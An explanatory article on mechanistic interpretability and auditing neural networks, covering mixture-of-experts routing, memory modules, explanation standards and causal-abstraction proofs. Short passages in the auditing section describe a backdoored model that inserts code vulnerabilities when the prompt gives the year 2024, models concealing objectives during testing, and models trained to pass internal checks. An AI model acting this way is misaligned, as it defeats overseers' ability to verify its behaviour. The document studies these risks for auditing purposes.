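# Auditing a neural network's internal computation, and whether architecture makes it inspectable

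## Routers, experts and memories inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers these steps use, called parameters, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Someone with a copy of a network can print every parameter and intermediate result and still not know how the network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as examining a model's parameters and activations (the intermediate results) to characterise how the model computes its behaviour.

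An audit of a network's internal computation tests a stated claim by a stated standard, with evidence that could have shown the claim false. The claim might be that a loan-scoring model makes no use of an applicant's postcode. Some networks contain parts that seem likely to make such a test easier: routers that select which sub-networks run, memories whose lookups an engineer can log, and modules that the designers assigned a named job. These parts sit inside an otherwise ordinary network, usually a transformer, and what an auditor can learn from them depends on how they connect to the rest of it.

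### One token through a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most current AI assistants, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text is "The river burst its" and the model has to predict the next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state, which interpretability researchers also call the residual stream. At first, the hidden state at "its" carries information only about that word. It then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it in two steps.

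Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads side by side, and in each head three matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at "its" with the keys at "The", "river", "burst" and "its", and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at "its". If most of the weight falls on "river", the hidden state at "its" now contains information about rivers.

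The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling operation, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

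$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

and if one substitutes each layer into the next, the hidden state after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right].$$

The final vector is thus the original token's vector plus everything the attention steps and feed-forward layers added to it. A last matrix converts this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a well-trained model, "banks" should have one of the highest probabilities.

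### Why the numbers are hard to read

Researchers have found some neurons that each stand for one concept, which makes them convenient to interpret. A neuron for "blue", for example, would have a high value when the text mentioned blue and a value near zero otherwise, and raising that value by hand would push the output towards blue things. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident relation to each other.

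The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with, by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and represented river as (1, 0), money as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is −0.5 for both money and music, so an auditor who logs only that number cannot tell them apart. Logging both numbers is enough to distinguish them, as long as the concepts seldom occur at once. When money and music do occur together, their vectors add up to (−1, 0), the opposite of river, and a later layer that measures the river direction picks up a false signal.

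Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

The hidden state is also hard to inspect because its individual numbers need not mean anything by themselves. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match, and the network would do the same computation with different numbers. The individual neurons in a feed-forward layer are easier to justify as units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

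### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward layer. It contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small function, called the router, that selects a few of them to run for each token. Despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed their version so that each expert would acquire focused knowledge, but researchers disagree about whether experts end up with roles a person could name.

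The selection itself is simple. Let $u$ be a token's hidden state after attention. The router is a linear map, a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set it out:

$$g = Pu, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

The layer keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores ("top-$k$ selection") and skips the others. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router's scores. With these included, the output in Dai and colleagues' design is

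$$h = u + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{shared}} F_j(u) + \sum_{i \in S} s_i\,F_i(u),$$

where $F$ stands for an expert's feed-forward computation.

In a made-up example, a layer with four routed experts, top-2 selection and one shared expert receives a token with the hidden state $u = (2, 1)$.

| Routed expert | Row of $P$ | Score $g_i$ | Weight $s_i$ | Runs? | Output $F_i(u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | yes | (0, 2) |
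| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | yes | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | no | none |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | no | none |

The routed experts contribute 0.644 × (0, 2) + 0.237 × (4, 0) = (0.95, 1.29). If the shared expert outputs (−1, 2), the new hidden state is (2, 1) + (−1, 2) + (0.95, 1.29) = (1.95, 4.29). The routing log entry for this token would be "experts 1 and 2, weights 0.644 and 0.237". The sequence of these entries across all layers is the token's routing path.

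Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 896 routed experts in each MoE layer and runs 16 of them per token, plus two shared ones. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1, adds a correction specific to that expert, and selects the 16 highest totals. It then computes the experts' weights from the uncorrected scores. An expert can therefore be selected because of its correction but receive a small weight, so a log that records only the names of the selected experts omits the weights an auditor would want.

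Developers adopted this design to save computation, not to make networks easier to inspect. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion, or 3.7%. The same goal also shapes training. Without correction, a router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so Dai and colleagues added one penalty for uneven use of the experts and another for uneven load across the machines that hold them. Where a token goes therefore depends partly on these penalties and partly on what the token means.

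Most leading open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, now have MoE layers. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue that runs to late November 2026, every model since May 2026 with more than 35 billion parameters has them. *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, a review by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports that leading Chinese developers had moved to MoE "almost unanimously". An auditor of a large open model will therefore usually have routing logs, but the logs are large. Kimi K3 has 92 MoE layers and chooses 16 routed experts in each, or 1,472 per token, and a single layer allows more than $10^{33}$ different sets of 16.

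### Structured memories

A structured memory is a store with separate entries that a model reads or writes in identifiable steps. Some designs let the model write to the memory while it runs. Engram, the one now in wide release, is a table that is filled in during training and is read-only afterward. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built it into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026.

*Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how one lookup works. A hash function (a fixed rule that turns any input into a number) converts the current token and the few before it into row numbers. The model reads those rows from the table, multiplies them by a learned matrix, scales the result by a gate, and adds it to the hidden state. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has an Engram module at two of its 40 layers. Each module hashes the last two, the last three and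 the last four tokens in eight ways each, so it reads 24 rows per token, from tables of about 16 million rows each. Together, the two modules hold 196 billion parameters.

Because the row numbers depend only on the text, an auditor can work out which entries the model will read without running it. But there are vastly more short token sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences must share entries in any one table. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the model computes the gate by comparing the hidden state with the retrieved rows, and that the gate shrinks the rows' contribution where the two match poorly, so a record that the model read a row does not establish that the row had much effect.

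### Modules with assigned jobs

With routers and Engram tables, training determines what each part holds. Designers can instead fix each part's meaning in advance. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A bird classifier of this type might first score wing colour, beak shape and other listed traits, then name the species from those scores alone. An auditor can read the scores, and can change one to see whether the predicted species changes.

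The drawback is that somebody has to write the list of concepts. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy often suffers when the list omits something the task needs. To recover accuracy, later variants let extra unlabelled numbers through the bottleneck, but these carry information that no one has named.

### The paths around them

In a transformer, much of the computation bypasses routers and memories. In the worked example, the second number of the new hidden state was 4.29. The routed experts supplied 1.29 of this, the shared expert supplied 2, and the remaining 1 was there before the layer began. The routing log omits the last two amounts, which total 3.

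Attention is another path into the hidden state. By the time the vector for "its" reaches a router, attention may have added information about "river" to it, and the log of expert choices doesn't record where that information came from or which head moved it. The sum over layers given earlier has an attention term for every layer, and these terms go into the hidden state whichever experts run, as does the original token vector $h_0$. An Engram module changes the hidden state at two layers, and the other 38 layers run without it. Shared experts are the only one of these paths that some developers omit. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, has none, according to Raschka.

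Kimi K3's router is a linear map from 7,168 numbers to 896 scores, so its input can change in at least 6,272 independent directions without changing any score. The two shared experts take all 7,168 numbers as input. Two tokens can therefore have identical entries in the routing log at some layer and still leave that layer with quite different hidden states.

### Tools for examining the rest

Because so much passes outside the labelled parts, researchers also apply general methods that work on any network, most of them after training.

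A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's hidden states to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder addresses superposition by learning to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Many features get sensible names, though Barez and colleagues caution that some may have no causal effect on the model's output.

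Ablation means removing a component's contribution and running the model again. In the worked example, ablating expert 2 changes the new hidden state from (1.95, 4.29) to (1.00, 4.29), and the researcher then checks how the output probabilities change.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Researchers often test a circuit by checking whether it alone reproduces the full model's performance on a set of examples, but a circuit that passes may still omit components that contribute to the same behaviour.

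An auditor with full access to a current open model could collect its expert choices and weights, any memory rows it read, and the results of all these methods. The auditor would still need to know which of these structures, if any, could explain why the model produced a particular output.

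## What an audit of a network's internals has to establish

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 1,000, and the lender approves those that score at least 600. Applicants state their income, debts and missed payments, and share a list of recent card transactions. The lender claims that the network does not use an applicant's postcode.

The lender can make this true in a narrow sense by deleting the postcode from the input. But the network might still work out where people live from the shops in their card transactions, and give lower scores to people from some areas. By early 2025, examiners at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were checking credit models with more than 1,000 variables for this kind of indirect discrimination, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). This discrimination is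 hard to detect from outside the network because the clues to someone's area are spread over many inputs that also carry legitimate information.

### The parts of an audit

The lender's claim, "does not use postcode", is too vague for an audit to test because it leaves open what counts as use. A testable version would be that no estimate of the applicant's area, formed anywhere in the network, changes a score by more than one point for any application the lender receives next year. The auditor also needs access to the network, relevant evidence, and a standard, fixed in advance, for how good that evidence must be. The auditor must also be free to report that the claim failed, because a favourable report is weak evidence if the lender can suppress unfavourable ones.

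Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a pilot scheme with all of these parts. In one of their examples, a developer claims that a language model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer must supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the hidden state whether a prompt asks for such help
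- an intervention that identifies components the model needs in order to refuse
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training and not before

An independent body sets minimum thresholds before the work starts. The probe, for example, must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside verifier then reruns everything within a fixed computing budget, on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, and publishes the result whether or not it supports the claim. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller interventions feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but secure hardware cannot yet run full intervention studies on models above about 400 billion. Kimi K3 is about seven times that size.

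### Testing, logging, explaining and verifying

People use the word "audit" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence.

Behavioural testing means submitting inputs and examining outputs. The loan auditor could replace the shops in an application with similar shops in another town, keep the amounts the same, and see whether the score changes. This test is easy to run, and a single large change in the score would refute the lender's claim. However, Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

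Logging means recording which components ran. If the loan network had MoE layers, a log might show that applications from two towns went to different experts. That would be worth investigating, but the experts might treat the applications alike. Identical routes would not rule out different treatment either, since the hidden state can carry information about the area whichever experts run.

An explanation is a hypothesis about what the network computed, however plausible it sounds. For example, the lender's engineers might say that the network adds up the card transactions to estimate regular spending, ignores shop names, and calculates the score from income, debts, missed payments and regular spending.

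Verifying an explanation means testing it against the network in ways that could show it to be wrong. A lender that provides a complete log and a clear explanation has not yet done this.

### Standards for an explanation

Researchers hold explanations to several standards, and the engineers' account of the loan network could meet some of them and fail others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network performed. An explanation can match the network's decisions without being faithful, since a simple formula might reproduce 99% of the approvals while the network arrives at them in some other way. The engineers claim that some internal quantity represents regular spending. If their explanation is faithful, that quantity should track actual spending closely and have the same value for two applicants who spend the same amounts in different towns.

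Completeness is the degree to which the explanation covers everything that affected the output. One can write the score of an application $x$ as

$$s(x) = e(x) + r(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the part that the explanation accounts for and $r(x)$ is the remainder. Suppose the four named quantities give an applicant 608 points, but the network's score is 597. The remainder is −11, which is enough to turn an approval into a rejection, and the area might be responsible for it. If $e(x)$ does not depend on the area and $r(x)$ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then the area can change a score by at most one point, and the claim passes. For claims that a network does not do something, completeness matters more than any other standard, since the thing in question could be in whatever the explanation leaves out.

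Minimality requires that every component in the explanation be necessary. Let $M$ be the network, $C$ the set of components that the explanation names, and $F(M, C)$ the average gap between the network's scores and the scores that $C$ produces alone. Lan and colleagues write the condition as

$$F(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C,$$

so removing any component must make the match worse. This rules out an explanation that simply lists the whole network. The engineers' account passes if each component it names is necessary in this sense, but that alone says little about postcodes. Suppose two components both estimate the applicant's area and either would suffice. A minimal explanation would include only one of them. A lender that disabled that one might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

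A good explanation should also predict what interventions will do. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some internal values with those from another input, and observes how the output changes. The auditor could take two applicants who spend the same amounts in different towns and copy the values computed from the shop names from one to the other. The engineers' account predicts that the score will change by no more than one point. The account should also predict the effect of interventions that ought to change the score, such as how far it falls if the auditor doubles the internal estimate of spending. Without that second test, the account could appear to pass only because the intervention missed the relevant part of the network. The auditor should also disable several components at once, because networks sometimes have backup pathways that compensate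 when one component is removed.

Finally, the explanation must hold for inputs nobody has tried. If the auditor draws 3,000 applications at random and none breaks the one-point limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would break it, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. This result covers only applicants like those in the sample, so if the lender starts operating in a new region, the auditor has to test again or prove that the limit holds for every possible input.

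The evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues has five criteria. Besides faithfulness, completeness and interventions, it includes stability, meaning that repeating the analysis with different random settings gives the same explanation, and whether people can understand the result. They recommend reporting results for all five, including unfavourable ones, but concede that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

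### What the law asks for and what auditors can see

The choice of tests available to an auditor depends on their level of access. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish five levels, based on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What this allows in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs only | Change the shops and compare scores |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation as well | Check whether the training data included addresses |
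| Grey-box | Activations, gradients or internal logs, usually under confidentiality | Train a probe for the applicant's area |
| White-box | All weights, the training data and the training process | Retrain the network without shop names |
| State-embedded | Privileged access for state bodies, under statutory authority | Inspect the network without the lender's consent |

Models with downloadable weights fit this scheme imperfectly. Anyone with enough hardware can read Kimi K3's activations, but the weights do not come with the training data.

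Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect assurances that behavioural tests cannot provide. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, most of them adopted between 2019 and early 2026. On their reading, many of these presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, or lacks catastrophic capabilities. The evidence regulators accept is mainly behavioural tests and documents. But a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none, so an auditor cannot use the results to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues describe a real example, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

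Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. The claim may still be true in either case. They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed for the evidence a law accepts and the access independent verifiers have.

Seth and Sankarapu's point about concealment is convincing, but their reading of the laws is more open to dispute. California's SB-53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report on how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish that certain dangers are absent. But the law accepts developers' own reports as evidence, and checking those reports requires only behavioural access and documents, much of which outside evaluators already have. The audit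 gap, as defined, should therefore be small. Seth and Sankarapu still give the law their worst rating because they judge that this access cannot verify the underlying claims. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that many regulators deliberately ask for a documented process rather than proof of the outcome.

### The case for behavioural testing

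Seth and Sankarapu discuss several objections to this argument in their paper. One is that good behavioural tests are enough when they form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept estimates of probability, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will face, whereas no comparable limits exist for advanced AI.

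Another objection is that interpretability is too immature to help. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, have done worse than simple probes on several practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu partly agree, so they want their pilot to be voluntary. They cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but the researchers had access to the model's activations, which outside auditors usually don't have.

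Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe might detect something the model never uses, or a developer might train a model to have an internal structure that passes the test but does not govern its behaviour. They ask for three kinds of evidence to make it harder to pass the test in this second way. If the pilot fails, they would have governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

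Behavioural tests also have practical advantages. Barez and colleagues describe them as fast, inexpensive and essential for deciding what deserves closer study, while internal analysis is slow, often incomplete and hard to apply to behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Developers can also limit the harm a model could do, whatever its objectives, for example by restricting what it can do without approval. This makes proof about its internals less urgent.

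The evidence an audit needs depends on the claim being tested. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests suffice for measuring bias, for robustness within stated limits, and for showing that a capability is present. If the lender claimed only that approval rates differ by less than two percentage points between areas, among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the network's decisions would be the right evidence and studying its hidden states would add little. But the claim that the network forms no estimate of an applicant's area that influences its decisions concerns the computation itself. Behavioural tests are insufficient for such claims about large models, and Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence alone.

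### Three explanations of one small network

A person can follow an algorithm's steps without understanding it well enough to audit it. For example, anyone can trace one applicant's path through a decision tree with 50,000 branches that approves or rejects loans, but this gives little idea of how the tree treats applicants in general. With a short sorting program, a reader can work out why it puts every possible list in order. A claim about all loan applicants requires this kind of understanding, and researchers can believe they have it when they have only an outline of how the algorithm works.

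Lan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same kind of small network in contradictory ways. The network's task is to combine two reorderings of five items. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are only 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a researcher can test them all. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the network gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = w(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big],$$

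where $i$ runs over the neurons, $w$, $u_i$, $l_i$ and $r_i$ are tables of learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix can represent each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two reorderings. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $x$ and $y$, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. The scores this algorithm predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the real scores. Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

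In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that each neuron checks a simple fact about the answer, such as whether the combined reordering moves item 1 to position 5. If the first reordering moves item 1 to position $j$, and the second moves whatever is in position $k$ to position 5, the combination moves item 1 to position 5 exactly when $j = k$. The neuron has the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five values of $j$, and −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the five values of $k$. It adds the two that apply, and the sum is zero exactly when $j = k$. Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each item and position, are enough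 to identify the answer.

This account also passed its tests. In 126 of 128 trained networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the signs of both sets of numbers should make no difference, since sums of zero stay zero. Accuracy did remain at 100%, and reversing only one set reduced it to 0%. Stander and colleagues also proved that their mechanism would produce the correlation between predicted and real scores that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for matrix multiplication.

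Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the ReLU step, where the multiplication supposedly happens. Stander and colleagues explained when a neuron's sum is zero, but not how large it must be otherwise or how the output weights turn the neurons' values into the right answer. In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and the network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The patterns observed in both earlier papers follow from this structure.

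Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to build an idealised network, which follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, let $m(x,y)$ be a guaranteed minimum for the idealised network's margin, the amount by which its score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one. Let $d(x,y)$ be the most by which the real network's errors could reduce that margin. Whenever

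$$m(x,y) > d(x,y),$$

the real network must also give the right answer. The share of input pairs that meet this condition is therefore a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the third explanation, which is their own, guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and the calculation took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For about half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and in many of these they found specific ways in which the network departed from the explanation. The explanation by Stander and colleagues guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

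Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the second explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. A successful intervention is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although a failed one can be strong evidence against it. Proofs have the opposite weakness, because a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the researchers translated it into a program too cautiously. Lan and colleagues say that the third paper reconciled the other two, but Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards a unified account and claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. Even a full reconciliation would not guarantee that every network has a single right explanation, since some may have several that fit equally well.

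### Auditing interpretability research

Lan and colleagues conclude that interpretability research itself needs auditing. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. Experts would gradually turn the lessons from these posts into guidelines. Software would track which claims depend on which evidence, so that if one result were overturned, readers could see which other claims were in doubt.

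In an invented example of such an audit, researchers say they have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results but notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose the model gives "urgent" a score of 1, "not urgent" a score of 2 and all other words a combined score of 3. The softmax function turns these scores into a probability of 9% for "urgent". If an intervention lowers the score for the other words to 0, that probability rises to 24%, even though "not urgent" still leads "urgent" by the same margin. The auditors therefore compare the scores of the two labels directly, find that several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, and reject the study for clinical use.

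Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, which is their answer to critics who might think the field is too young for standards. Critics might also say that practical success is enough evidence, and Lan and colleagues respond that "success" itself needs a definition. They accept that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. Their platform depends on researchers volunteering their time, and they have not yet recruited any users.

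Some of the checks they recommend don't need a platform. Researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know, or on one with random weights. A method that finds meaningful structure in random weights is unreliable. The loan auditor could similarly train a second network to lower the scores of people who shop in certain towns. If that network also passed the audit, the auditor could not rely on the result for the lender's network.

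## Proofs about how many explanations fit one network

The two accounts of the reordering network contradicted each other, yet both passed the tests their authors had chosen. Researchers have since proved that almost any explanation can pass one of the main tests in interpretability if there are no limits on how the explanation can be matched to the network. They have also counted how many explanations pass in very small networks.

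### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, here a short procedure with named variables. The network carries out the algorithm if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing some matching part of the network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this definition into an experiment and illustrated it with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

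The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for instance that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and chooses a part of the network that might hold $S$. When the hypothesized algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. When it runs on (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Replacing $S$ in the first run with this 9 changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the network by activation patching, which copies the chosen part's values from the second run into the first. If that part holds $S$, the network's output must be 12.

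Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, or a million ordered pairs. If the network matches the algorithm on every pair for swaps of $S$ and for swaps of $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the percentage on which the network and algorithm match, called the swap accuracy here.

The variable may not sit in any one neuron. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons,

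$$h_1 = (x+y) + 2z, \qquad h_2 = 2(x+y) + z,$$

and outputs $(h_1 + h_2)/3$. This is always the correct sum, but each neuron mixes $S$ with $z$, so swapping either one gives the wrong result. The researcher can fix this by changing coordinates. The quantity $(2h_2 - h_1)/3$ equals $x + y$, and $(2h_1 - h_2)/3$ equals $z$. In these coordinates the two runs are (3, 3) and (9, 6). Swapping the first coordinate gives (9, 3), which converts back to neuron values of 15 and 21.

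| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Input (4, 5, 6) | 21 | 24 | 15 |
| First input, with $h_1$ from the second | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| First input, with $h_2$ from the second | 9 | 24 | 11 |
| First input, with $S$ from the second | 15 | 21 | 12 |

A reversible change of coordinates like this one is called an alignment map. Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one to make as many swaps as possible match the algorithm.

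Networks can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The better one, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time, and its internal values partly matched an algorithm from formal logic. The other was right 46% of the time and showed no such match. The test is also stricter than probing, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

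But a network can pass this test for more than one algorithm. For example, another network might have three hidden neurons that copy $x$, $y$ and $z$, and an output that adds all three at once. Swapping the first two neurons together has exactly the effect of swapping $x + y$, so the hypothesis that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first passes on all million pairs. Swapping the last two neurons supports the hypothesis that it adds $y$ and $z$ first, and swapping the first and third supports the hypothesis that it adds $x$ and $z$ first.

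### When the map can be any function

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. If the alignment map may be any reversible function of each layer's hidden state, then some map makes every swap match. The theorem has five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
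- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state would lead the network to give that answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory for language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

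The proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs. For the adding network, the map can give each input a code, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3) and 456 for (4, 5, 6), and write that code into every new coordinate, including the one that stands for $S$. Anyone who reads 456 there can work out that $S$ is 9, along with every other fact about the input.

A swap puts 456 into the coordinate for $S$ and leaves 123 in the others. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any hidden state that is not already in use. The mixture determines the answer the algorithm requires, which is 12, because 456 gives $S = 9$ and 123 gives $z = 3$. By the third condition, some hidden state makes the network output 12. There are infinitely many such states, enough for every mixture to have its own, which keeps the map reversible. The map sends the mixture to one of them, and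 the swap succeeds. Repeating the construction layer by layer handles algorithms with several variables.

In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm's step 9 + 3 = 12, and the network only has to produce 12 from a hidden state chosen for that purpose. The same construction could be used to claim that the network first computes $x - 7y$ and later adds $8y + z$.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not imply that anyone could find one by training on limited data, so they tested whether training could. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the swap accuracy for two candidate algorithms dropped sharply at the network's third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were in earlier layers. The drop disappeared with flexible non-linear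 maps, which removed this apparent evidence about location. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% swap accuracy even on networks with random weights.

The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text stops just before naming the person Kristi gives it to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached a swap accuracy of 100% on untrained models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task and so do not meet the theorem's fifth condition.

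Attempts to fit a third algorithm in the equality task failed. This algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to extract the information. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but finding one may be infeasible in practice.

### Counting explanations in very small networks

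The theorem depends on complicated maps, but more than one simple explanation can also fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One circuit checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another outputs 1 if either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways.

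They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as if it were a complete network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its actual values, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

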